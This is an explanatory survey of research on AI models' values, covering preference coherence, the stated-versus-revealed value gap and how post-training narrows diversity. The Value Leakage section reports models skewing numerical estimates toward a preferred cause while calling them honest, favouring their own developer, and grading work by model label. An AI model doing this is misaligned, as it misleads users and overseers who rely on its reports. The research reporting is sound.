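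where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time.

No set of utilities can fully fit a cycle, in which a model prefers a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog, and a dog to a parrot. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. The utilities also predicted choices that had not been used to fit them, and the predictions were better for larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

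The most widely discussed result was a set of exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$ to the utility of saving $N$ people from each country. In GPT-4o, saving one person from Japan was worth about as much as saving ten from the United States. If two countries have the same $a$, the rate between them is

$$\frac{N_{\text{US}}}{N_{\text{Japan}}} = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a}$$

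A gap of $2.3a$ between the curves gives a rate of ten to one, and half that gap gives about three to one. Small changes in the fitted curves can therefore change the rate greatly.

Other researchers have used forced choices to rank Schwartz's values. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) reports 366,120 choices by eight models. Four models ranked universalism first, four ranked security first, and all eight ranked either power or hedonism last. For Claude Haiku 4.5, universalism won 92.2% of its comparisons and power won 5.3%.

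The survey study found a different pattern, with stimulation first in most of the closed models it profiled, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) ranks the ten values for models working as agents, inside programs that give them tools and instructions. It ranked stimulation eighth when Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code and tenth when it ran in OpenClaw. Universalism was first in one program and third in the other. Zhang and colleagues matched their questions to Schwartz's values after the fact, which may explain part of the disagreement.

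### Are the preferences coherent?

Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held when they changed the language, wording, capitalisation and option labels. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. They had five models make the same kind of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. They used 50 outcomes involving money, animals, human lives, world events and the AI's own future.

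The broad order of the outcomes barely changed between contexts. The average rank correlation between pairs of contexts was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Saving a life stayed above receiving money, which stayed above debt. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the order was especially unstable among outcomes about human lives and among those about animals.

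The relative sizes of the utilities changed more. Suppose a cure has a utility of 3 and a cash prize 1.5 in a school essay, but 3 and 0.6 in a Reddit post. The cure is then worth two prizes in the essay and five in the post, so the ratio is 2.5 times as large in the post. For the typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio among the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The typical change between two contexts was smaller, at 1.55 times, because the first figure compares only the extremes. A utility near zero can also make a ratio enormous, so the median is more informative than the extreme cases.

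Some of the shifts concern the results that had worried people most. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when the task was a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

Rewording the prompt had a much smaller effect than changing the task. In a separate experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked models to compare two countries on questions such as which had better "vibes" or was more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%.

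Both sides are partly right. Large models rank outcomes in a roughly stable order, which is hard to explain if their answers are noise. But the precise rates vary too much to support the claim that a model values one nationality at ten times another. It is also unclear why a model's choices change with the task. A ghostwriter would make different choices for a Reddit post and a school essay without changing their own mind, and a model may likewise be inferring what such a text would contain. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate this from a change in the model's own preferences.

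Models can also answer numerical questions inconsistently. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a model's answers to several kinds of question fit one set of dollar values. All six models failed the test, and changing the kind of question sometimes reversed which of two offers ranked higher.

### Stated values and choices in stories

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show through their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, comparing the principles they state in general terms with their decisions in detailed scenarios.

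The values a model states can differ sharply from those it acts on. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compares models' stated rankings of 16 values with rankings derived from their choices in risky dilemmas. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th when asked directly, but it came first in the rankings based on their choices. The rank correlation between the two lists was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. With only 16 values, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the lists look unrelated rather than opposed. The models' choices were also more consistent across contexts than their stated rankings were across wordings.

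*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) describes one case in which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the value of social power in a question about health in Nigeria, then picked the action that expressed that value.

#### One question in four formats

Part of this gap comes from how researchers ask their questions. In an invented example, researchers ask a model whether privacy or truthfulness matters more, 100 times in each of four formats. Privacy's score is the share of answers that chose it, leaving out answers that didn't pick a side.

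| Format | Privacy | Truthfulness | Neither | Privacy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose, privacy listed first | 70 | 30 | – | 70% |
| Must choose, privacy listed second | 45 | 55 | – | 45% |
| May answer "equal" or "it depends" | 4 | 6 | 90 | 40% |
| Story about a patient's medical records | 90 | 10 | – | 90% |

Someone who ran only one of these tests could report that the model puts privacy first or that it puts truthfulness first, depending on the test. All four results could come from a model that usually treats the answer as depending on the case, tends to pick the first option, and protects medical records. Averaging the first two rows removes the effect of order but also hides it, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50% and look undecided. The third score is based on only ten answers and excludes the most common response.

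*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in real models. The team repeated the comparison of 16 values with 24 models and varied which answers the models could give. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose in both tests, its stated and revealed rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the direct questions, and the team excluded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. But when models could give such answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because few firm choices remained for ranking the values.

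So 0.7 describes how well Llama's firm stated priorities match its forced choices, not how often it has a firm priority. Across the 24 models, between 48% and 100% of answers to the direct questions were neutral when the team allowed neutral answers. Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This seldom brought a model's choices closer to its ranking, and it made the Claude models' choices match less well.

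The format can also create a difference between two models. Pfeffer and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was much more utilitarian than GPT-4o on trolley problems, in which sacrificing one person saves several. Their prompt referred to the scenarios by name, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and always listed "Yes" before "No". *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) points out that a request for advice can trigger a refusal or an answer meant to please the user, and that a model may have memorised a famous scenario. When the prompts were reworded to address these problems, GPT-4o gave utilitarian answers 99% to 100% of the time, the same as the reasoning models.

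### Do preferences change what models do?

A choice in a dilemma is still an answer to a hypothetical question. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. They first had seven models choose between outcomes and fitted a ranking for each model. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, so the preferences were as coherent as Mazeika and colleagues would expect.

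Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imagined competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the entries without seeing the promise. They preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

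The judges could detect better work. A direct appeal to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61.2% of the time. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, the entry beat one with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. So a consequence can affect the work, at least when the model has been trained to avoid that consequence. In three of the four groups of outcomes, both options were lives saved, so a model might have little reason to write worse for the option it ranked lower.

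Values had more effect in tests where the answer was a matter of judgement. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. According to the summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, lowered its assumed number of spots per giraffe several times and ended at 36 million, while repeatedly describing the estimate as honest. Qwen and Gemini models often said that they were aiming for the good donation.

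The same team asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the company was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slight bias against Google. In another test, coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. They gave higher marks to answers labelled as coming from more capable models.

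Many of these effects were small. Most of the tests were also partly circular, because Betley and colleagues inferred the value from the bias it was supposed to explain. In one test that avoids this problem, the team asked models how much they liked various leisure activities, then separately asked them to pick at random between two activities for a user. GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models favoured the activities they had said they liked.

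The two studies are compatible because Zhou and Ackerman compared mostly good outcomes and looked for extra effort, while the giraffe question set a good outcome against a bad one and required the model only to give a convenient number. In an exploratory test, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. A coherent ranking can therefore affect behaviour, but it may not act as a goal in every task.

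### Values in real conversations

Researchers can see which values a model expresses in ordinary use by reading real conversations instead of inventing dilemmas. But the results depend on what users ask for and on who labels the replies.

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, began with 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week of February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept the 308,210 in which the reply called for judgement rather than mainly facts. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model read the conversations and named the values in each reply, whether stated or implied by the advice. If a user complained about their role at work and Claude suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency". In a validation sample, human reviewers agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time.

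This produced 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Three-quarters of the values, including "filial piety", each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. The common values mostly describe doing a job well, which reflects both what Claude is like and what people use it for.

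The rarer values depended heavily on the task. Huang and colleagues compared how often a value appeared in each kind of task with how often it would appear if the task made no difference. A value present in 1% of all conversations would then appear in about 50 of 5,000 conversations about relationships. By this measure, "healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics.

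Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of conversations, offered a different way of looking at them in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. It resisted strongly in 3.0%, mostly when users wanted harmful or unethical content and expressed values such as "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism". Claude was more likely to state its ethical principles openly in these conversations. A few of Claude's replies expressed values such as "dominance" and "amorality", which helped researchers find possible jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

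*Claude's values across models and languages*, Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up on newer models, covers 309,815 conversations with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in 20 languages. The team merged the 3,307 values into 339 and looked at which ones tended to appear together, controlling for the task, the topic and the user's own values. Four contrasts summarised the main patterns: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution.

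Sonnet 4.6 was the warmest and most deferential of the three, while Opus 4.7 was the most cautious and criticised users' work more often. Replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic suggests that someone asking for feedback on a business plan in Hindi could get a different impression from someone asking in Russian.

The average differences between models are small. On the scale from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 scored 0.38 standard deviations closer to caution than Sonnet 4.6. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time. The four contrasts together account for only 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments.

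In both studies, a Claude model labelled Claude's replies. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the 2026 team translated 800 conversations into eight languages to check for bias between languages, but could not rule it out. The choice of labeller can greatly affect the results. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares Claude models with GPT-4o on traits such as creativity. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.20 for being more creative than GPT-4o when a Gemini model judged, and 0.65 when a Claude model did.

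Conversations also seldom force a model to choose between values. Claude can be helpful and honest in thousands of replies without showing which it would give up if the two conflicted. Forced-choice questions test this, but in situations that may rarely arise.

### What a sound test would need

Researchers should first check their questions, because an ambiguous one can make a consistent model look inconsistent. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes such a check for 146 series of outcomes, each meant to get steadily better. GPT-5.5 compared every pair of outcomes within a series, in both orders. Before reaching a verdict, it had to give the best argument that the supposedly better outcome was better and the best argument that this was unclear. People should also check a sample, since models can agree on a doubtful reading, as the question about friends shows.

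The test should ask each question with the answer options in both orders, in several wordings and languages, and within several tasks. It should allow "it depends" as an answer and report how often the model chooses it. The results should give a range for each value and the conditions that shift it. If the model ranks values differently when it writes a school essay, an average over all tasks will not predict its ranking in that essay.

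A study that finds no effect needs a comparison showing that its measure could have detected one, as Zhou and Ackerman's appeal for effort does. Studies of conversations need labels from people and from models made by more than one company.

The most demanding requirement is that a value measured in one setting predicts how models differ in another. Researchers would state the prediction in advance and then check it. A high honesty score is not very informative if nearly every model gets one. The score would be much more useful if higher-scoring models were also more likely to admit, during a long programming job, that their code had failed.

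## Does training as an assistant narrow the range of values?

Post-training makes a model's answers more alike, and in some experiments it also made minority views harder to get on request. But the training text already covers some cultures far more than others, so an assistant's narrow range of values can come from that text as well as from post-training.

### The cultural skew of the text

A model trained only on text, with no training as an assistant, can still change the values expressed in a document when it summarises it. From June to October 2021, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3, an early base model, summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures (*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, 2026). GPT-3 described Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. It turned Simone de Beauvoir's feminist argument into dating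 advice based on fixed ideas about women, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a text about controlling immigration. Its summaries of UN and UNESCO documents stayed closer to the originals, perhaps because many countries had already agreed on the wording.

Johnson and colleagues attribute the changes in GPT-3's summaries to the dominance of American sources in its training text, more than 93% of which was in English. That is plausible, but they interpreted a small number of chosen texts by hand and did not compare GPT-3 with a model trained on a different mix of text. GPT-3 was also a weak summariser by later standards, so some of the changes may have been ordinary mistakes.

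Newer results suggest that assistant training moves models' answers further from those of the people surveyed. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared the base and assistant versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions from an international opinion survey. They measured the distance between the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers and the shares of people who chose those answers, where 0 is a perfect match. From the base version to the assistant version, the distance rose from 0.094 to 0.270 in Gemma, from 0.088 to 0.274 in Qwen and from 0.108 to 0.163 in Llama.

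They also had the models predict individuals' answers to the World Values Survey from other answers by the same person. Gemma's accuracy fell only slightly, from 42.1% for the base version to 40.4% for the assistant. But the assistant left very little probability for answers other than its top choice. Average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10 nats, which means the typical probability given to the person's real answer fell from 22% to under 2%.

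### How rewards amplify a majority

Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing the whole spread of what people write. Training on rewards has a different objective. The developer wants answers with a high reward $R$, but charges the model for moving away from the base model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

A larger $\beta$ makes moving away more expensive. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution by setting the derivative for each answer to zero. This gives $\log\pi(y) = \log\pi_0(y) + R(y)/\beta + c$, where $c$ is the same for every answer, and therefore

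$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}}$$

Each answer's weight is its base probability times an exponential of its reward. Take the question of whether to tell a friend about a cheating husband, where the base model gave "tell" 59% and the alternatives 41%. If "tell" earns a reward that is higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, its weight grows by a factor of $e^4 \approx 54.6$:

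$$\frac{0.59 \times 54.6}{0.59 \times 54.6 + 0.41} \approx 0.99$$

With $\beta = 1$, "tell" would reach only 80%. If the reward favoured the alternatives by the same amount, they would reach 97% with $\beta = 0.25$ despite starting as the minority, so the reward can outweigh what the model learned from the text.

The reward gap can come from a slim majority of raters. Reward models usually learn from pairs of replies, and the standard method sets the gap to the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one reply to the other. If 55% of raters prefer "tell", the gap is $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, that gap raises "tell" to 99%.

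*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty leaves some probability on every answer the base model could give, including minority answers. In the first example, the alternatives keep about 1.3% of the probability, so someone who asked 16 times would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one.

According to the formula, two answers with equal rewards should keep their original proportions, but real training can still reduce variety. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), small models learned from a reward that only distinguished valid answers from invalid ones. With all eight random base models, nearly every answer became valid and variety collapsed, although models of the same kind could have stayed much closer to the ideal spread. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps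 falling without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy.

Training on example replies should narrow the range of values less than reward training does. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training on examples tends to cover all the common kinds of answer in them, whereas reward training can settle on one. But training on examples can only cover the kinds of answer they contain.

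### Where the variety goes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of answers from the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Variety was the average distance between the embeddings. The table shows how variety changed, as a percentage of the base model's.

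| Version | Example replies | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety while learning from example replies, all written by two other models. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model and learned from a wider set of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and lost little.

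In Olmo 3, the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the rewards. The reinforcement learning had no penalty for moving away from the base model, yet it changed variety least. But it mostly rewarded things such as correct mathematics and working code, so it did little to favor one moral view over another.

The Think version lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a test that includes contested topics, but its answers still contradicted each other often, and more often than the Instruct version's did. Answers with similar embeddings can therefore take opposite positions. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions came from several coherent views or from confusion. On other tasks, part of the lost variety was wrong answers. Among correct answers alone, 83% of the decline remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on one set of programming problems.

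Post-training can also make a model worse at adapting to a person. Sorensen and colleagues gave models a description of a task and a few examples, such as one person's earlier judgements, and had them predict the next one. Across 76 comparisons between base models and their assistant versions, accuracy fell significantly in 35 and rose in 7. On tests of general ability in the same format, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. The assistants could still learn from examples, but they were worse at using them to override what they would otherwise predict.

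### Do different models give the same answers?

If every company's assistant narrows towards the same answers, switching assistants will not help a user who wants a different answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered 26,070 open-ended requests from real chats and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, collecting 50 answers from each model to each request. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, measured by the cosine between embeddings. For pairs of different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the answers called time a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver.

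As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety, so the effect is real but much smaller than it first looked.

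The metaphors were also less evenly split than the original description suggests. In the data that Jiang and colleagues shared, 90.2% of the answers compared time to a river and 3.3% to weaving, with many rare metaphors making up the rest. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so we can't tell whether the models are narrower than people without human answers to the same request. The similarity could also come from pretraining rather than post-training, since the models learned from much of the same web text.

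Personal advice is a subject closer to values, and *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compares the advice of models with that of people. It uses 1,280 situations that people had described on Reddit and sorts the replies into five approaches: constructive comfort, constructive challenge, neutral practical help, comfort that enables a bad choice, and harsh cynicism. Constructive comfort made up 46.2% of the human replies that Reddit users had favoured, but between 91.3% and 99.8% of the replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

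The effective number of approaches, $e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}$, measures how varied the replies are, where $p_i$ is the share of replies that take approach $i$. It is 5 if all five approaches are equally common and 1 if only one appears. The human replies scored 3.87, and the three models' replies scored between 1.01 and 1.45. A language model classified the replies. When a different model classified them, the size of the gap changed, but the human replies still scored higher.

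Kumar and colleagues also followed Olmo 3 through training. Constructive comfort rose from 26.9% of replies in the base model to 70.2% after training on the example replies and 78.2% after training on the preference pairs, then fell slightly to 74.0%. This is better evidence that post-training causes the narrowing, because every version came from the same base model.

### Which data change which values

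Post-training can also change a model's values in ways developers did not intend. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) tracks 265 values through the training of Olmo 3, using 43,960 requests that each involve a trade-off between two values without naming them. A judge model scored how strongly each reply favoured each of the two values, and these pairwise results gave a ranking of the values after every training stage.

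Safety-related values ranked low in the base model because it readily continued harmful requests. Values such as "trauma responsiveness" rose when Olmo learned from example replies, which included a safety dataset. They then fell during training on preference pairs, while values such as "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure" tended to rise. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking least.

Much of this may come from models' tendency to refuse requests. On some of the values, a reply could get the top score by refusing, so a model that refuses more will seem to hold all of those values more strongly. Claude models' rankings had a strong positive correlation with this tendency, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had a strong negative one. In a second test designed to avoid refusals, the safety-related values still tended to correlate with each other.

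The researchers then tried to predict how training would change the model's values. For preference pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected reply from those for the preferred one, averaged the differences over the dataset and measured how far the average pointed along each value's vector. The predicted order of changes usually correlated with the actual order, and 1% of the data was enough for a similar prediction. Activations even gave a moderately good prediction for a dataset of buggy code. Training on that dataset lowered some safety values, although nothing in its wording concerned safety.

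Training Olmo on a dataset meant to teach harmlessness made it less safe. The preferred reply in each pair was safer than the rejected one, but both were often worse than what Olmo would have written before this training. The effect of a dataset therefore depends on the model being trained as well as on which replies the raters chose.

### When narrowing is useful

A model that matched the full spread of human writing would also write contemptuous and cruel text as often as people do. It would be unreliable too. The base models that Sorensen and colleagues tested produced a valid answer less than 20% of the time when given only a description of a task. Olmo's base model solved school mathematics problems in 56% of attempts and the Think version in 93%, although both nearly always found the answer within 16 attempts. A judge model chose the post-trained versions' stories over the base model's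 more than 97% of the time, even though the post-trained stories were more alike.

Restoring human variety can make a model worse. Kumar and colleagues trained Olmo's Instruct version to imitate the Reddit replies, and its effective number of approaches rose from 2.33 to more than 4. But much of the new variety was harmful. Where the human had challenged someone constructively, the imitation models were harsh and cynical 57% to 68% of the time. In a blinded study, 178 people experienced in giving advice ranked each imitation model above the ordinary one only about a quarter of the time, even when they judged what would help most in the long run.

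These reasons justify removing bad answers but not reasonable ones, and reward training does not reliably distinguish the two. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many replies and found that reward models agreed with people less when raters disagreed with each other or thought the replies were similar in quality. A developer may therefore amplify a difference between replies that most people would not recognise.

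A narrow default does less damage if users can override it. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat, as long as it stops doing so once it learns that the user is vegan.

### Unexpressed or no longer represented?

A model's ordinary answers cannot show whether it has lost a view or only stopped expressing it unprompted. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), using everyday dilemmas with two reasonable actions, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. The dilemmas covered six dimensions of cultural difference, each with two sides. For each of the twelve sides, the researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose that side.

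At the start, the models could follow either side when told to. With supervised training, they soon chose the trained side by default on nearly all new questions. As training went on, they also became worse at following the opposite side on request, even on topics left out of the training, such as work and family. Reward training and training on preference pairs had similar effects. The networks generalised from the training prompts to requests for the opposite view, which the formula for reward training does not predict by itself because it treats each prompt separately.

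A model that ignores such a request may be refusing it or may be unable to tell which answer fits. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues asked the models which of the two actions expressed a given side. The models' ability to identify the action declined along with their ability to follow instructions, so most failures coincided with a loss of recognition rather than refusal.

They then gave the final Llama models a little extra training on recognition questions alone. Recognition and the ability to follow either side both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained default. Some models that no longer picked the opposite action could still argue for it in their own words. Both results suggest that the earlier training had blocked access to the view more than erased it. But the recognition prompts closely resembled the instructions,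 and the extra training may have retaught some of the distinction. A useful control would measure how quickly a model that had never learned the distinction picks it up.

Probes provide more direct evidence that a model can represent a value without expressing it. Kumar and colleagues trained probes on the activations of models that had read a situation but not yet replied. The probes identified the suitable approach more accurately than the models' replies expressed it. When the prompt included guidance drawn from a human reply, Olmo was about three times as likely to produce a constructive challenge within six attempts, so it had some ability that it rarely used. The character directions from early in Olmo's pretraining also still steered the finished assistant.

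A model that had lost a view should fail to recognise it, probes should detect the view no better than chance, and retraining should take about as long as learning it the first time. The one-sided training comes closest to producing these results, but it is far more extreme than the mixed training of a commercial assistant.

### Ways to keep more views available

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three goals for pluralistic models. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable views, which is what a voter needs to understand a debate. A steerable model adopts whichever view the context calls for. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each view as often as some population does, which is what a pollster needs to simulate a survey.

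Modular Pluralism, an earlier system for the first goal, combined a general model with several community-specific ones and used another model to summarise their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this directly. For steerable models, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists reward models fitted to individual users and methods that learn a group's preferences from a few examples. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) inferred short written profiles of people's values from their judgements. The profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in those judgements, and grouping people by profile predicted their answers far better than using the same number of demographic groups.

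Spectrum Tuning, the method that Sorensen and colleagues propose, trains a base model on more than 40 collections of data in which many answers are possible, such as different people's opinions. They compared it with base models and ordinary assistants by generating 100 answers per task and counting the distinct valid ones. These are averages over the three model families:

| Model | Description only | Description and three examples |
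|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary assistant | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 49.2 |

Models trained with Spectrum Tuning also matched the target distributions, most of which were distributions of human answers, better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons and worse in one. But they generally scored below ordinary assistants on tests of general ability and often failed to follow requests for a particular length.

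Dierking and colleagues keep reward training but add a penalty for straying from a chosen mix of views. If $p(s)$ is how often view $s$ would appear after ordinary reward training and $q(s)$ is the target, the best compromise is

$$p^*(s) \propto p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 as the penalty gets stronger. In the earlier example, reward training left the alternatives to "tell" with 1.3%. With the original 41% as the target, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 brings them back only to about 9%, and an $\alpha$ of 0.9 to 32%. In two preliminary tests on a small Llama model, a practical version of the method moved the mix of views on one cultural dimension closer to its target while rewards pushed another towards one side. The developer still has to decide what the target should be.

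Users can get some variety without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among answers that could be classified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

Kumar and colleagues compared 13 training methods. The one that worked best for advice separated a reply's approach from its wording. They first trained Olmo on those of its own replies whose approach was closest to a human's, and then rewarded it for quality. In a second blinded study, 159 people expected this model's advice to help more in the long run than the ordinary version's, but also thought it more likely to do harm.

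## Why did earlier writers expect literal obedience, and what did language models change?

Developers can now tell a model which values to favour by describing them in English or giving it examples. For most of the history of computing nobody could do this, and writers on AI warned that a powerful machine would pursue exactly the goal its makers gave it, even if they had left out something important. Most of these warnings were about the difficulty of writing a goal down in code and of getting a machine to act on what its makers meant, though people often remember them as predictions that machines would misunderstand language.

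### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he noted that a computer could already learn to beat its programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours. He expected such machines to find strategies nobody had foreseen and act on them faster than people could react.

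Wiener compared automatic machines to the broom in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which fetches water until the boy nearly drowns. He also retold "The Monkey's Paw" by W. W. Jacobs, in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. In his industrial example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped production.

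The owner of the bottle factory chooses output as the goal and leaves out the condition that somebody has to buy the bottles. The failure is in writing down the goal rather than in understanding a sentence, and it becomes a disaster because nobody notices in time. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they need to make certain beforehand that its goal is what they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

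In his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener predicted that machines that learn would be as "literal-minded" as magic, doing exactly what their programs specified. A machine set to win a war game would sacrifice its own side unless the programmed definition of victory included survival. People usually get what they want by checking each stage and correcting course. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first self-regulating car without a handle for taking back control.

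### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, made the problem more vivid. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The essay describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which resets time until it gets a future that scores well on whatever measure the user enters. In the example, the user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept instructions in English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and sets the score to rise with her distance from the centre of the building. The device then produces a future in which the gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

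If $p(x)$ is the ordinary probability of a future $x$, and $k(x)$ is the chance that the device keeps that future instead of resetting time, the probability of ending up there is

$$P(x) = \frac{p(x)\,k(x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,k(x')}$$

Suppose firefighters would normally rescue the mother one time in 100, and an explosion would happen one time in a million. If the device is a million times as likely to keep the explosion as the rescue, because the explosion moves her further, the explosion becomes 100 times as likely as the rescue.

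A human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building, so the user does not think to forbid it. If the user forbids explosions, the mother might instead fall from a window and break her neck. The user also cares whether she is burned, whether the rescue traumatises her and whether the family dog survives. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

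Here too, the failure occurs when the goal is written down. The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so it can't misread an instruction or ignore its intent.

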